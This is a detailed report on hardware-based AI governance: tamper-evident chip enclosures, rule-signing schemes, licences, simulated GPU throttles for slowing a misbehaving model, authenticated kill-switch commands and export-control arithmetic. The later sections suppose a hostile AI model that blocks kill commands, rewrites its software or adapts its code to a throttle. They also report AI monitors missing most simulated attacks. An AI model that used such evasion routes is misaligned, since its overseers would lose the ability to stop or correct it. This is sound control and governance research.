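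Repairs are another problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If each enclosure held one accelerator, staff could replace the whole unit. A larger enclosure would be quicker to design, but it would need spare accelerators inside, because opening it for repairs would compromise its security.

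### Seals and inspections

Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. They therefore recommend starting with tamper evidence, which needs no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery. They propose adapting seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use, and expect results within one to three years. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but doing so secretly across much of a data centre would be far harder than defeating a single seal.

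*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding random inspections and a register of chips. Each device could also log when it was switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. In the paper's calculation for factory checks, testing one device in every 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them. The same arithmetic applies to installed chips, if inspectors always recognise tampering when they examine a device. The chance rises to more than 99 per cent for 5,000 tampered devices and falls to about 10 per cent for 100. Inspectors sampling at this rate would therefore be likely to detect tampering on the scale that a large training run would need, but unlikely to find a few altered chips.

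A government that openly abandons an agreement can break the seals and keep computing, as a smuggler can. Only a tamper response could stop either, and a government is the attacker most likely to defeat it. The case for using flexHEG to check a cooperative owner is therefore stronger than the case for using it to stop a hostile one.

### Who could change the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if they carry the right signatures. Its makers could give signing power to the chip's owner, the chipmaker, one government or a group of states. One government's signature would be enough to enforce its own export controls, though foreign buyers might distrust a chip whose rules that government sets.

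For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a small group of major states or blocs to all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, and the devices would then lock or fall back to baseline rules. If the group could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. Without that option, a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and would gain most from doing so if it had secretly removed the limits from its own. But if extensions were too easy, a state could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

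A voting system would avoid single-state vetoes but could let a majority act against a minority's interests. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority could adopt a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country.

Signature requirements affect rules and licences in opposite ways. With three signing parties, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed | Changing a rule | Stopping a chip by refusing its licence |
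|---|---|---|
| Any one | One party can do it alone | All three must refuse |
| Any two | Two parties can overrule the third | Two must refuse |
| All three | Any party can prevent it | One refusal is enough |

An owner worried about arbitrary power would want new rules to require every state's signature but a licence to require only one. Aarne and Petrie suggest single-signature licences as a safeguard, because the states could then disable someone's chips only if they all agreed. This would also make it harder to deny a licence to an owner with one friendly government.

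### Shared rules and individual refusals

The proposal's supporters argue that a government cannot easily use the rules against one company, because the same rules apply to every user. Owners can inspect the open-source firmware and see everything the device sends out. The 2024 report compares this with a cruder alternative, in which a government lets only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and orders them to monitor their customers. The report predicts that governments would impose some such control anyway if they came to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology.

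Requiring a licence weakens this argument, because an authority can then refuse one user for reasons unrelated to what the chip is computing. The designers acknowledge this and classify licences as "discretionary enforcement mechanisms", separate from rules. Requiring licences only for large computations reduces the harm a refusal can do, but leaves the authority just as free to refuse. Even if the rules carried international signatures, a government that issued the licences could still refuse them to its own companies.

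Rules that expire bring back some of the same power even without licences, since the signatories can stop every chip by failing to agree. The designers considered permanent limits on future rules, but doubted that early versions could support them or that governments would agree to bind themselves. Petrie and colleagues conclude that using the devices for verification, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea. Owners could still choose to lock their own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to others that they had done so.

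Aarne and Petrie also see a strategic danger in enforcement. If one state secretly defeated the limits on its own chips, its rivals would remain bound by theirs, and that state could veto any change that would release them. Under an agreement based on verification alone, the rivals could respond immediately. Aarne and Petrie therefore think such an agreement would probably be more stable, even though it is easier to leave.

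### What the developers have built

In August 2024 the first report described work on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts, at a cost of less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The developers did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use in detail. This showed one way to observe an accelerator, which is much easier than controlling its data or withstanding an attack on the enclosure.

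The enclosure for AI accelerators, the purpose-built guarantee processor and the software to check complex rules were still proposals at that point. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment would take two to four years if it was easy to fit into existing data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 18 months for convincing prototypes. In April 2026, Ansari quoted an assessment of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

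Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still use them for AI development after that. Data centres that opened without flexHEG would need added hardware, new firmware or ordinary inspections instead.

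## Slowing AI workloads through the memory system

If a licence check finds that a chip no longer has permission to run at full speed, something on the chip has to slow it down. The designers of licence schemes have said little about how to do this. Ma and Forzani worked on the problem at Princeton University with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, and published their results in July 2026. They looked for parts of a GPU's memory system that language models depend on more than other programs do, and designed four small circuits that can restrict those parts while the chip runs. They tested the slowdown only in simulation.

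### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers a request in two phases. In prefill it reads the prompt, processing all the tokens at the same time. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Arithmetic often limits prefill and memory limits decode, according to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. (Xiaoyu Ma works at Google and is not the Ma of the Princeton paper.)

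Prefill and decode use the same weights but reuse them to different degrees. In prefill, with a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the chip can fetch a weight once and use it 4,096 times. In decode, each answer needs the weight for only one token at a time, so the chip can reuse it only across the answers it is generating simultaneously. Operations per byte therefore rise with prompt length in prefill and with the number of answers in progress in decode.

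Ma and Forzani simulated a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 12,288 outputs, the size used in the Mixtral model. Processing a prompt of 4,096 tokens (prefill) gives about 1,755 operations per byte, and generating 128 answers simultaneously (decode) gives about 123. An A100 needs about 153 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so prefill is far above the threshold and decode is below it. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports the same division in measurements on real GPUs, where prefill uses the Tensor Cores heavily and decode waits for memory.

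Real decode programs can run well below the speed these figures allow. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared an H100 with the L40S, a cheaper GPU with less than half the memory bandwidth, in tests with 32 simultaneous answers and 32-bit arithmetic. The L40S matched or beat the H100 on four of the five matrix multiplications in a model layer, and neither chip came near its theoretical limit. The Princeton team therefore needed a detailed simulation to find out what a particular cut would do.

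### Ten possible cuts

Ma and Forzani used Accel-Sim, which simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, configured to resemble an A100. They simulated optimised programs for matrix multiplication and for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. They took the sizes of these operations from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and chose one matrix multiplication from each phase for detailed tests.

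The researchers then reduced one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or raised a delay eightfold, and measured how much longer the program took. A program that loses 80 per cent of its speed takes five times as long to run.

| Resource cut to one eighth | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost | Circuit designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ways | 80% | 3% | Yes |
| L2 latency (raised eightfold) | 3% | 80% | Yes |
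| L2 response rate | 66% | 19% | Yes |
| Shared memory ports | 63% | 17% | Yes |
| L2 sets | 71% | 1% | No |
| Off-chip memory latency (raised eightfold) | 12% | 36% | No |
| Off-chip memory bandwidth | 34% | 51% | No |
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% | No |
| L2 clock | 70% | 30% | No |
| Off-chip memory clock | 60% | 68% | No |

(The paper's text gives 30 per cent instead of 36 for the effect of off-chip latency on decode.)

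A cache sorts data into sets by memory address, and each set has a fixed number of slots, called ways. The simulated L2 cache has 16 ways, and the deepest cut leaves two. In prefill, many cores reuse the same blocks of data, which the L2 cache normally holds. When the cache has room for only a few of these blocks, the chip has to fetch the rest repeatedly from off-chip memory, and a program previously limited by arithmetic speed then spends its time waiting for data. Decode slows very little because it reuses little of the data it keeps in the L2 cache.

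Delaying memory accesses slows decode more than prefill. A GPU core holds many groups of threads, and when one group is waiting for data the core works on another. During prefill, there is enough arithmetic to keep the core busy even when the L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond. Decode does so little arithmetic on each piece of data that the core runs out of work while it waits.

The simulated decode program lost 51 per cent of its speed when off-chip bandwidth was cut to one eighth. A program that had been using all of the bandwidth would have lost 87.5 per cent, so this one can have been using no more than about a quarter of it before the cut. Delay was probably already limiting its speed, which would explain why added delay slowed it so much. A decode program that used more of the bandwidth might lose less speed from added delay and more from a bandwidth cut.

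Each request combines prefill and decode, so the effect of a throttle depends on the balance between them. If a chip spends one second reading a prompt and nine seconds writing the answer, cutting the L2 ways to an eighth would lengthen the total from 10 seconds to about 14, and raising the L2 latency eightfold would lengthen it to about 46. The L2 ways would matter more when summarising a long document in one line. Operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, as Ma and Patterson note, and could then use a different throttle on each.

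Ma and Forzani rejected the clock controls even though slowing the interconnect's clock had the largest effect on prefill. Lowering a clock affects all programs more evenly, and they wanted to spare those that were not language models. Clocks would be the obvious choice for an authority willing to slow every program, because GPUs already have circuits to adjust them. Cutting the number of cache sets changed where the cache placed data, and at some settings a larger cut slowed the program less than a smaller one.

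The team also considered restricting arithmetic directly. Switching off whole cores is simple but slows nearly every program. Selectively restricting the arithmetic units would require redesigning the core.

### Four circuits

The four circuits are modelled on mechanisms already used in processors, so that they take little effort to design and check. Each has several settings between full speed and the greatest slowdown. Ma and Forzani estimate each circuit's size by counting its flip-flops, which store one bit each.

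Each of the L2 cache's 40 banks holds a list of the ways it may fill at each setting. When the chip selects a setting, the bank puts new data only into the listed ways, but programs can still read data already in the others. The lists take 5,120 flip-flops (8 settings × 16 ways × 40 banks). The paper gives this as the number per setting, but it covers all eight. Intel's server processors have a similar control for dividing a cache between programs.

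To raise the L2 latency, each bank holds an incoming request in a buffer while a counter runs down, and then lets it through. Counting up to 1,600 cycles takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, and the request itself takes 256 bits. For 40 banks the total is

(11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops

This count gives each bank room for one waiting request. A bank that held each request for 1,600 cycles and accepted no others while holding it would handle fewer than one per microsecond, which would also slow prefill drastically. The 3 per cent figure for prefill requires adding delay without reducing throughput, which would take a buffer with room for many requests. In the extreme case, where each bank receives a new request every cycle, the 40 banks would need to hold about 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. That is a twentieth of the A100's L2 cache but about 1,500 times the published estimate.

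A counter in each L2 bank limits the response rate by issuing a credit every few cycles, at most eight cycles apart. The bank can send data back to the cores only when it has a credit. Each bank needs a 3-bit counter, one bit for the credit and a 256-bit buffer, so 40 banks need 10,400 flip-flops.

The remaining circuit throttles the shared memory inside each core. This memory has 32 banks, each of which can normally serve one request per cycle. The throttle puts the banks into groups and lets only one bank in each group serve a request at a time, so at the strongest setting the memory serves four requests per cycle instead of 32. The circuit needs no extra flip-flops because it only reroutes requests the core already stores. *The AI Kill Switch*, an undergraduate thesis by Malek (2026), proposes this throttle and specifies the circuit at register-transfer level, a precise description of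 how data moves between storage elements in each cycle, which engineers can turn into a chip layout.

The shared memory throttle can slow only some of the cores, but the L2 throttles act on the whole chip, so they cannot slow just one of two language models that share it. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature already divides a chip's cores, cache and memory between users. Ma and Forzani describe that feature as coarse and static, whereas their throttles can change while a program is running.

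The circuits would be small even with the larger buffer. Ten thousand flip-flops hold about 1/30,000 as many bits as an A100's L2 cache. This count excludes the logic that selects settings and compares counters. It also excludes the engineering time needed to check the design, which may cost a chip maker more than the silicon.

### How quickly the chip slows down

A circuit changes its setting in one clock cycle, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. Ma and Forzani applied each cut while the prefill program was running steadily, and counted the instructions it completed in every 1,000 cycles. After the deepest cut to the shared memory ports, the speed settled within about 5,000 cycles and stayed within 15 per cent of its new average. It settled in 2,000 to 3,000 cycles after shallower cuts, and in 5,000 to 7,000 after cuts to the L2 response rate.

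Limiting the L2 ways took about 80,000 cycles to take effect, because the program could keep using data left in the closed ways until it moved on to other data. The speed also fluctuated much more afterwards. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. The paper gives the delay as 50 milliseconds, nearly 900 times as long, so the throttle is much faster than reported.

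They could not measure a settling time for decode in the same way. With extra L2 latency, the cores completed instructions at a similar rate for most of the run, and the accumulated delay appeared at the end, when a few remaining instructions took a very long time.

Two throttles together can do more or less than their separate effects would suggest. If each doubles a program's running time and they act independently, the program should take four times as long with both. The team tested pairs in this way, setting each cut to the depth that roughly halved the speed on its own. They summarised the result in a score, which in terms of running time T is

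score = log (T with both × T with neither ÷ (T with the first alone × T with the second alone))

A positive score means that the pair slows the program by more than the two separate effects multiplied together. (The printed formula uses performance instead of running time, which would reverse the sign, but the explanations fit the version given here.)

Most pairs scored below zero, because once one shortage is holding a program back, another at a similar point adds little. The exceptions that Ma and Forzani discuss all involve off-chip memory. In prefill, fewer L2 ways force the chip to fetch more data from off-chip memory, so slowing that memory at the same time causes an extra slowdown. In decode, a slower memory clock and a narrower memory connection reinforced each other. None of the four circuits controls off-chip memory, so a chip maker who wanted these combinations would have to add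 another control.

### Which programs lose speed

To test how much the throttles would slow other software, the team ran six programs from Nvidia's sample code that were unrelated to language models, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three L2 throttles slowed all six far less than they slowed the language model programs. The same was true of the shared memory throttle, except on FDTD3d, a type of calculation used to simulate waves, which also relies on shared memory.

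Six small samples at their default settings are a narrow test, and other programs do depend on the L2 cache. The H100's L2 cache has two halves that often store copies of the same data, which leaves less room for anything else. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a new version of Accel-Sim to compare this design with a hypothetical H100 whose cache is undivided. A program that finds the lowest-weight set of links connecting every point in a network took 24 per cent longer on the divided cache, and an image-recognition network also ran noticeably slower. Cutting 14 of 16 ways would leave such programs with far less cache, so a hospital or laboratory that shared its GPUs with a language model could lose more speed than the six samples suggest.

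The throttles' effects also depend on the amount of work in a batch, whatever the phase. Ma and Forzani varied M, the number of tokens in the multiplication, from 128 to 4,096. Only the L2 latency throttle had much effect at small values of M, while the other three did at large values. The changeover came between about 512 and 1,024. Based on operations per byte alone, off-chip memory should stop limiting multiplication with this matrix at an M of about 160. The higher changeover point in the simulation is plausible because a program needs more parallel work to hide a long delay than to balance the average flow of data.

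A server that mixes prompts and answers in one batch can therefore fall anywhere in this range, as can a decode server with many hundreds of users. The control system would have to know the batch size or switch on more than one throttle. The authors suggest choosing combinations of throttles to suit the mixture, but they do not describe a controller for this.

Long conversations could weaken the L2 latency throttle by making attention a larger share of the running time. A model stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache and reads them back during attention. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger batch does not let the chip reuse these results, because each conversation has its own. In the Princeton simulations, attention in decode was much less sensitive to L2 latency than the matrix multiplications were. This hardly affected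 the total running time, because attention took up a small part of it.

But the simulated conversations had at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of English. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* found that attention becomes the main bottleneck when the context is extremely long. An AI agent that works through a large body of code may therefore slow down by much less than 80 per cent. Restricting off-chip bandwidth would probably slow such an agent more, because that bandwidth limits attention in decode, but again the design has no circuit for this.

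### What the simulation can and cannot support

No chip with these throttles exists, and Ma and Forzani tested them only in simulation, using Accel-Sim. On a real A100, they measured how heavily each program used the Tensor Cores, the L2 cache and the off-chip memory, and confirmed that prefill and decode form two distinct groups.

The simulator's own errors are large. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a recent version with four real GPUs, including the A800, a close relative of the A100. Even with the memory sizes and speeds that Nvidia publishes, the simulated running times for the A800 were wrong by 32.5 per cent on average. Adding the team's findings about the caches reduced the error only to 28 per cent. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) reported that the standard Accel-Sim was wrong by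 100 per cent or more for 10 of 143 programs on the RTX A6000, a GPU of the same generation as the A800.

If Accel-Sim overestimated every running time by a third, its predicted percentage changes would still be right, but these experiments alter the memory system, which it models least well. The difference between 80 per cent and 3 per cent is too large to be explained by simulation error, and it has a clear physical cause. The difference between 66 per cent for the L2 response rate and 63 per cent for the shared memory ports is not meaningful. Wang and colleagues found that the A800's L2 cache has 40 banks with 16 ways each, which supports the Princeton model on that point.

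Newer chips are harder to predict. The original Accel-Sim cannot represent several features of the H100, and when Pan and colleagues adapted it to that chip, its timings for matrix multiplication were off by 46 per cent. One of the new features lets a group of cores fetch a block of data from the L2 cache once and share it. In a simulation with extra L2 bandwidth, programs that did not share blocks ran up to 2.64 times as fast, while those that shared them widely gained little. Programs that share blocks widely would presumably also lose less from a lower L2 response rate. Pan and colleagues also found that the H100's divided cache made almost no difference to attention in prefill, although it caused 20 per cent more L2 misses. Dividing the cache removes much less of it than a cut to one eighth, so this finding does not contradict the Princeton result, but it suggests that small cuts might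 achieve nothing.

Ma and Forzani expect the general pattern to hold on other GPUs but accept that the ranking of the throttles may change. A chip maker would have to measure the effects again for each generation and set the depth of each cut to match.

The Princeton team did not simulate training, so their study does not show how much a training run would slow down. Prefill resembles training in processing many tokens at once, as Ma and Patterson point out, so the throttles that slow prefill would probably slow much of a training run. But training also works backwards through the model to calculate corrections, updates the weights and exchanges results between chips. The lack of training results is a serious gap for export controls or a treaty, where the main concern is often the training of a large model. The Princeton team aimed instead to restrain a finished model that had begun to misbehave.

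### Turning the throttle on

Ma and Forzani consider two ways to trigger a throttle. A detector on the chip could recognise dangerous behaviour by itself, or a trusted outside authority could send an authenticated command. They treat detection as a separate research problem and design only the part that comes after it.

Forzani had already built a version of the outside command for an undergraduate thesis. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a design in which the command is a 64-byte message. A circuit picks the message out of the data that the GPU writes to memory, so there is no software setting that an operating system or an AI model could change. The circuit checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject old messages. A valid command disables or throttles the chip. In register-transfer-level tests on two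 GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, the logic accepted genuine commands and refused repeated ones.

The check took about 1,376 cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the A100's clock speed, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. However, the sender and the chip share a key, so anyone who extracted it from the chip could issue valid commands. The public-key signatures in Petrie's security blocks avoid that risk, and Ma and Forzani mention them as a way to validate a trigger.

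A hostile model might try to block the command, so Forzani experimented with hiding it in ordinary sentences that only a language model could decode. The disguise was poor, because statistical tests could pick out the sentences and the decoding program behaved differently from normal AI work. If the command never arrives, the chip stays at full speed, a weakness that expiring licences avoid.

On-chip detectors are further from being ready. Ansari mentions one simple signal: the share of a program's instructions that multiply and add, which is unusually high in AI workloads. Rahman and Tajdari can usually identify training from a GPU's routine readings. Both methods identify the kind of program running, but a detector for the Princeton throttle would have to judge whether a model was behaving dangerously. Two conversations with the same model can produce identical hardware readings even when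 only one is part of an attack.

AI companies currently look for such behaviour by having other AI systems read what a model writes. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitors missed 20 of them in all ten runs and reliably caught only eight. At OpenAI, an alarm goes to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is more than 30 million times as long as the slowest prefill throttle takes to settle. Any gains, which could be large, would therefore have to come from better detection rather than faster circuits.

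### Who could get around it

Ma and Forzani assume that the adversary may be an AI model, a person or both. The model may control the operating system and rewrite its own programs, and the person may have physical access to the chip, but neither can alter its circuits. Under that assumption, no software can remove the throttle. The assumption probably holds for an AI model that acts only through software, but it may not hold for a government or a large company with the right equipment. The sealed enclosure around the guarantee processor is meant to protect against such owners. A throttle intended to withstand them would need similar protection for both its trigger and its four circuits.

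Software might also adapt to the reduced resources without tampering with the throttle. The authors think this would recover little speed, because the programs they tested already divide their work to suit the chip, and because the restricted resource soon limits performance whatever the software does. The argument is reasonable, but they did not report a contest in which programmers, or an AI model, tried to write faster code for a throttled chip. Such a contest could be run in simulation at little expense, and chip makers could use the results to choose restrictions that are harder for software to adapt to.

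The paper counts it as a success if the model switches to a smaller version of itself to keep up its speed, since the smaller version should be less capable. An operator with spare hardware could instead spread the work across more chips, which no limit on a single chip can prevent.

### Slowing instead of stopping

Ma and Forzani argue for slowing AI workloads because an operator who sees a worrying sign usually cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. They want a response that operators can strengthen as evidence accumulates. They regard an AI system's capability as a combination of the quality and speed of its output. A throttled system either takes longer to produce work of the same quality, which gives people time to investigate, or falls back on a weaker model.

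OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to assess an alarm. At a fifth of its normal speed, an agent would do in that time what it could otherwise do in six minutes. If the alarm proved false, the agent's user would have lost 24 minutes of work, compared with 30 for a complete stop. In computing time alone, slowing has no advantage over stopping, because it takes as much from a harmless agent as from a dangerous one. Its advantages are that other programs on the chip keep running, the agent does not lose its place, and an operator who knows this may act sooner and on weaker evidence. Ma and Forzani also point out that a shutdown switch is a single point of failure.

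A shutdown is better than throttling when the danger is clear, because a slowed attack can still succeed. OpenAI told Axios that it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. An operator could use both, throttling at the first alarm and shutting down if people confirm it.

Some harmful acts need very little computation. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and needs 100 to delete a set of files, the strongest throttle only lengthens the deletion from two seconds to ten. The L2 throttles also spare most programs that are not language models, which protects a hospital's calculations but would also protect ordinary software that a model has already written and started. According to Axios, powerful AI systems run across many machines. Slowing one chip has no effect on a copy of the model running on another, so the operator has to know where all the copies are and be able to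 reach every one.

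## How limits on single chips bound a large computation

Large AI models run on many chips at once, so the effect of a limit on each chip depends on how many chips the owner has. The total work a fleet can do, in FLOP, is

total work = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × fraction of speed left × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip reaches on a given program. A throttle lowers the fraction of its speed that a chip keeps, and an operating licence limits how long the chip can run, but neither affects the number of chips.

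### A training run counted in licences

The sample licence in the firmware scheme allows one chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles. Assume that the chip runs at 1.7 GHz, has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about that of an H100 at 16-bit precision) and reaches 40 per cent of it. The licence then lasts 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days, and the chip does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 588,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 425,000 of these licences. A company could use them on 425,000 chips in a week, or on 30,000 chips over 14 weeks. No single licence would look unusual, so the authoriser could notice the run only by adding up the licences it had issued to each owner.

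The number of licences needed depends heavily on utilisation and numerical precision. At full utilisation 170,000 would be enough, and a program using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, might need only 85,000. An authoriser that wanted a firm ceiling would therefore have to issue no more than 85,000. A developer working at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision would then run out of licences after a fifth of the permitted work.

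An authoriser also can't tell from total computation whether the chips ran one large job or many small ones. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 100,000 chips does 10²⁶ FLOP every 29 days, even if it only answers customers' questions. The licences that keep such a service running would also be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run every month.

### Slower chips, or more of them

The strongest throttles in Ma and Forzani's simulations cut a program's speed by about 80 per cent. Ma and Forzani did not simulate training, but if a throttle slowed it by as much, the owner would need five times as many chips or five times as long. The fleet of 100,000 chips would take 145 days instead of 29 to finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run. At 1 per cent of full speed, as in RAND's licence scheme, it would take nearly eight years.

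These figures leave out communication losses, which usually grow with the number of chips. An owner who bought five times as many throttled chips would therefore probably not recover all of the original speed, although slower chips also need less bandwidth between them.

The same arithmetic applies to chips that a manufacturer slows down before export. Export controls rest on the assumption that buyers cannot make up for the lost performance by combining lower-performance chips, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to prevent this.

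### Work left after renewals stop

After an authoriser stops renewing licences, the average chip in a fleet with staggered expiry dates still has half of its current licence left, plus any spare licences:

work left = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × licence length × (½ + spare licences per chip)

For 100,000 of the chips described above, this gives:

| Licence length | Work left, no spares | Work left, one spare each | Chips stopped by a two-day renewal failure, no spares |
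|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | All |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29% |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7% |

If each chip held a 30-day licence and one spare, the fleet could start and finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run after the authoriser had decided to stop the fleet. With one-day licences, the fleet could complete less than a fiftieth of that run, but a two-day failure in the renewal system would stop every chip.

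Spare licences do not remove this trade-off, because a chip cannot distinguish a network failure from a refusal to issue new licences. For every chip to keep working through a three-day failure, each must always hold at least three days of permission. The fleet could then do at least 10²⁵ FLOP after a refusal, however long each licence lasts.

If owners renew licences three days ahead, the authoriser can only limit how much permission the chips hold beyond those three days. The average chip holds three and a half days of permission with one-day licences and 18 days with 30-day licences. The one-day licences require 100,000 renewals a day, compared with about 3,300 for the 30-day licences.

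Chips that slow down instead of stopping add to the total computation indefinitely. At 1 per cent of full speed, the unlicensed fleet would do another 10²⁵ FLOP every 290 days.

### Fast links inside a fixed set

RAND's fixed-set proposal would limit how many chips can work together. The manufacturer would group preauthorised chips into a pod, where they could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. On the assumptions above, a pod of 256 chips, the size in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, would take about 31 years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Owning more pods would help only if they could train one model together.

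When several pods train one model, each would normally keep its own copy of the model and work on a different part of the training data. The pods would then exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, which take up about as much space as the weights themselves. A finished model in use needs to transfer much less data, because it only receives questions and sends answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes limiting the bandwidth of each pod's outside links to a level that is enough for using a model but makes a large training run take, for example, 100 times as long.

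If a model has 500 billion weights and each gradient takes 2 bytes, one exchange of gradients between pods moves about a terabyte. If the pods compute for 10 seconds between exchanges and each pod's outside link carries 1 gigabyte a second, the exchange takes 1,000 seconds and the run takes about 100 times as long. Inside an ordinary data centre, a single GPU's link often carries more than 50 gigabytes a second. The 1-gigabyte link could still carry 250 million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, far more than 256 chips would generate.

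Inference and other work that splits into separate jobs would therefore hardly slow down, provided that each job fits inside a pod. A very small pod could not hold a large model, so it would limit inference too.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser version, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. An authoriser could raise the cap for a trusted customer, but somebody would again have to hold the keys. A fixed set of chips needs no renewals but would be harder to repair, because a replacement chip would not be preauthorised.

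Both versions are still proposals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists restricting cluster configurations as an unsolved problem, and leaves open whether existing security modules could support such restrictions or new protocols and hardware are needed.

The United States has tried a much milder limit on links. Its first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were fast at arithmetic and had links carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as nearly identical to the unrestricted chips apart from slower links and, on the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

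A fixed set of chips would slow outside links far more, but developers have a strong incentive to find training methods that communicate less. Regulators would have to leave a wide margin when setting the link speed, and could lower it only for new pods.

### Caps fixed at manufacture

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of link speed and adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

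TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The rate is for calculations that do not skip zeros, and the rule uses the number format that gives the highest TPP. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for export to China, does 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2,368 in either format.

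That is just below one of the thresholds in the US control list, which the bureau corrected in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The list also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H20's density is about 2.9. The main limits now in force are:

| US limit | Threshold | Applies to |
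|---|---|---|
| Export licence for data-centre chips | TPP of 4,800, or 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | One chip |
| Case-by-case review for China and Macau, instead of presumed refusal | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | One chip |
| Supercomputer rule | 200 petaflops at 32 bits, or 100 at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | A cluster |
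| Remote-access rule | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total | A data centre, or several linked ones |

The control list caps the H20's arithmetic but not its memory bandwidth, which at 4 terabytes a second is higher than the H100's 3.35. The memory-or-arithmetic limit shows how much this matters:

| Trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits | Program with 20 operations per byte | Program with 100 | Program with 600 |
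|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 335 | 989 |
| H20 | 80 | 148 | 148 |

IFP reported that the H20 was about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, which matches the difference in memory bandwidth. The H20's advantage should disappear above about 44 operations per byte, or roughly 44 answers in progress at once. The H100 is nearly seven times as fast on programs limited by arithmetic speed, as much of training is.

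The cap therefore did much of what its designers wanted in 2023, but they had assumed that training mattered most. IFP argued in 2025 that inference had become part of developing frontier models, because developers use it to produce training data and run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. IFP recommended adding memory bandwidth to the control list.

The bureau did use memory bandwidth in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which introduced the case-by-case review in January, but it did so to open a route for exporting stronger chips. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same arithmetic rate as the H100 and faster memory. The rule also caps the total TPP exported at half of the total shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China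 and Macau*.

A limit on each chip cannot stop its owner from building a cluster that breaks the supercomputer rule. About 2,700 H20s reach the rule's limit of 200 petaflops. IFP calculated that the Chinese companies that had ordered about 1.3 million H20s would have needed almost 500 separate clusters to stay below that limit.

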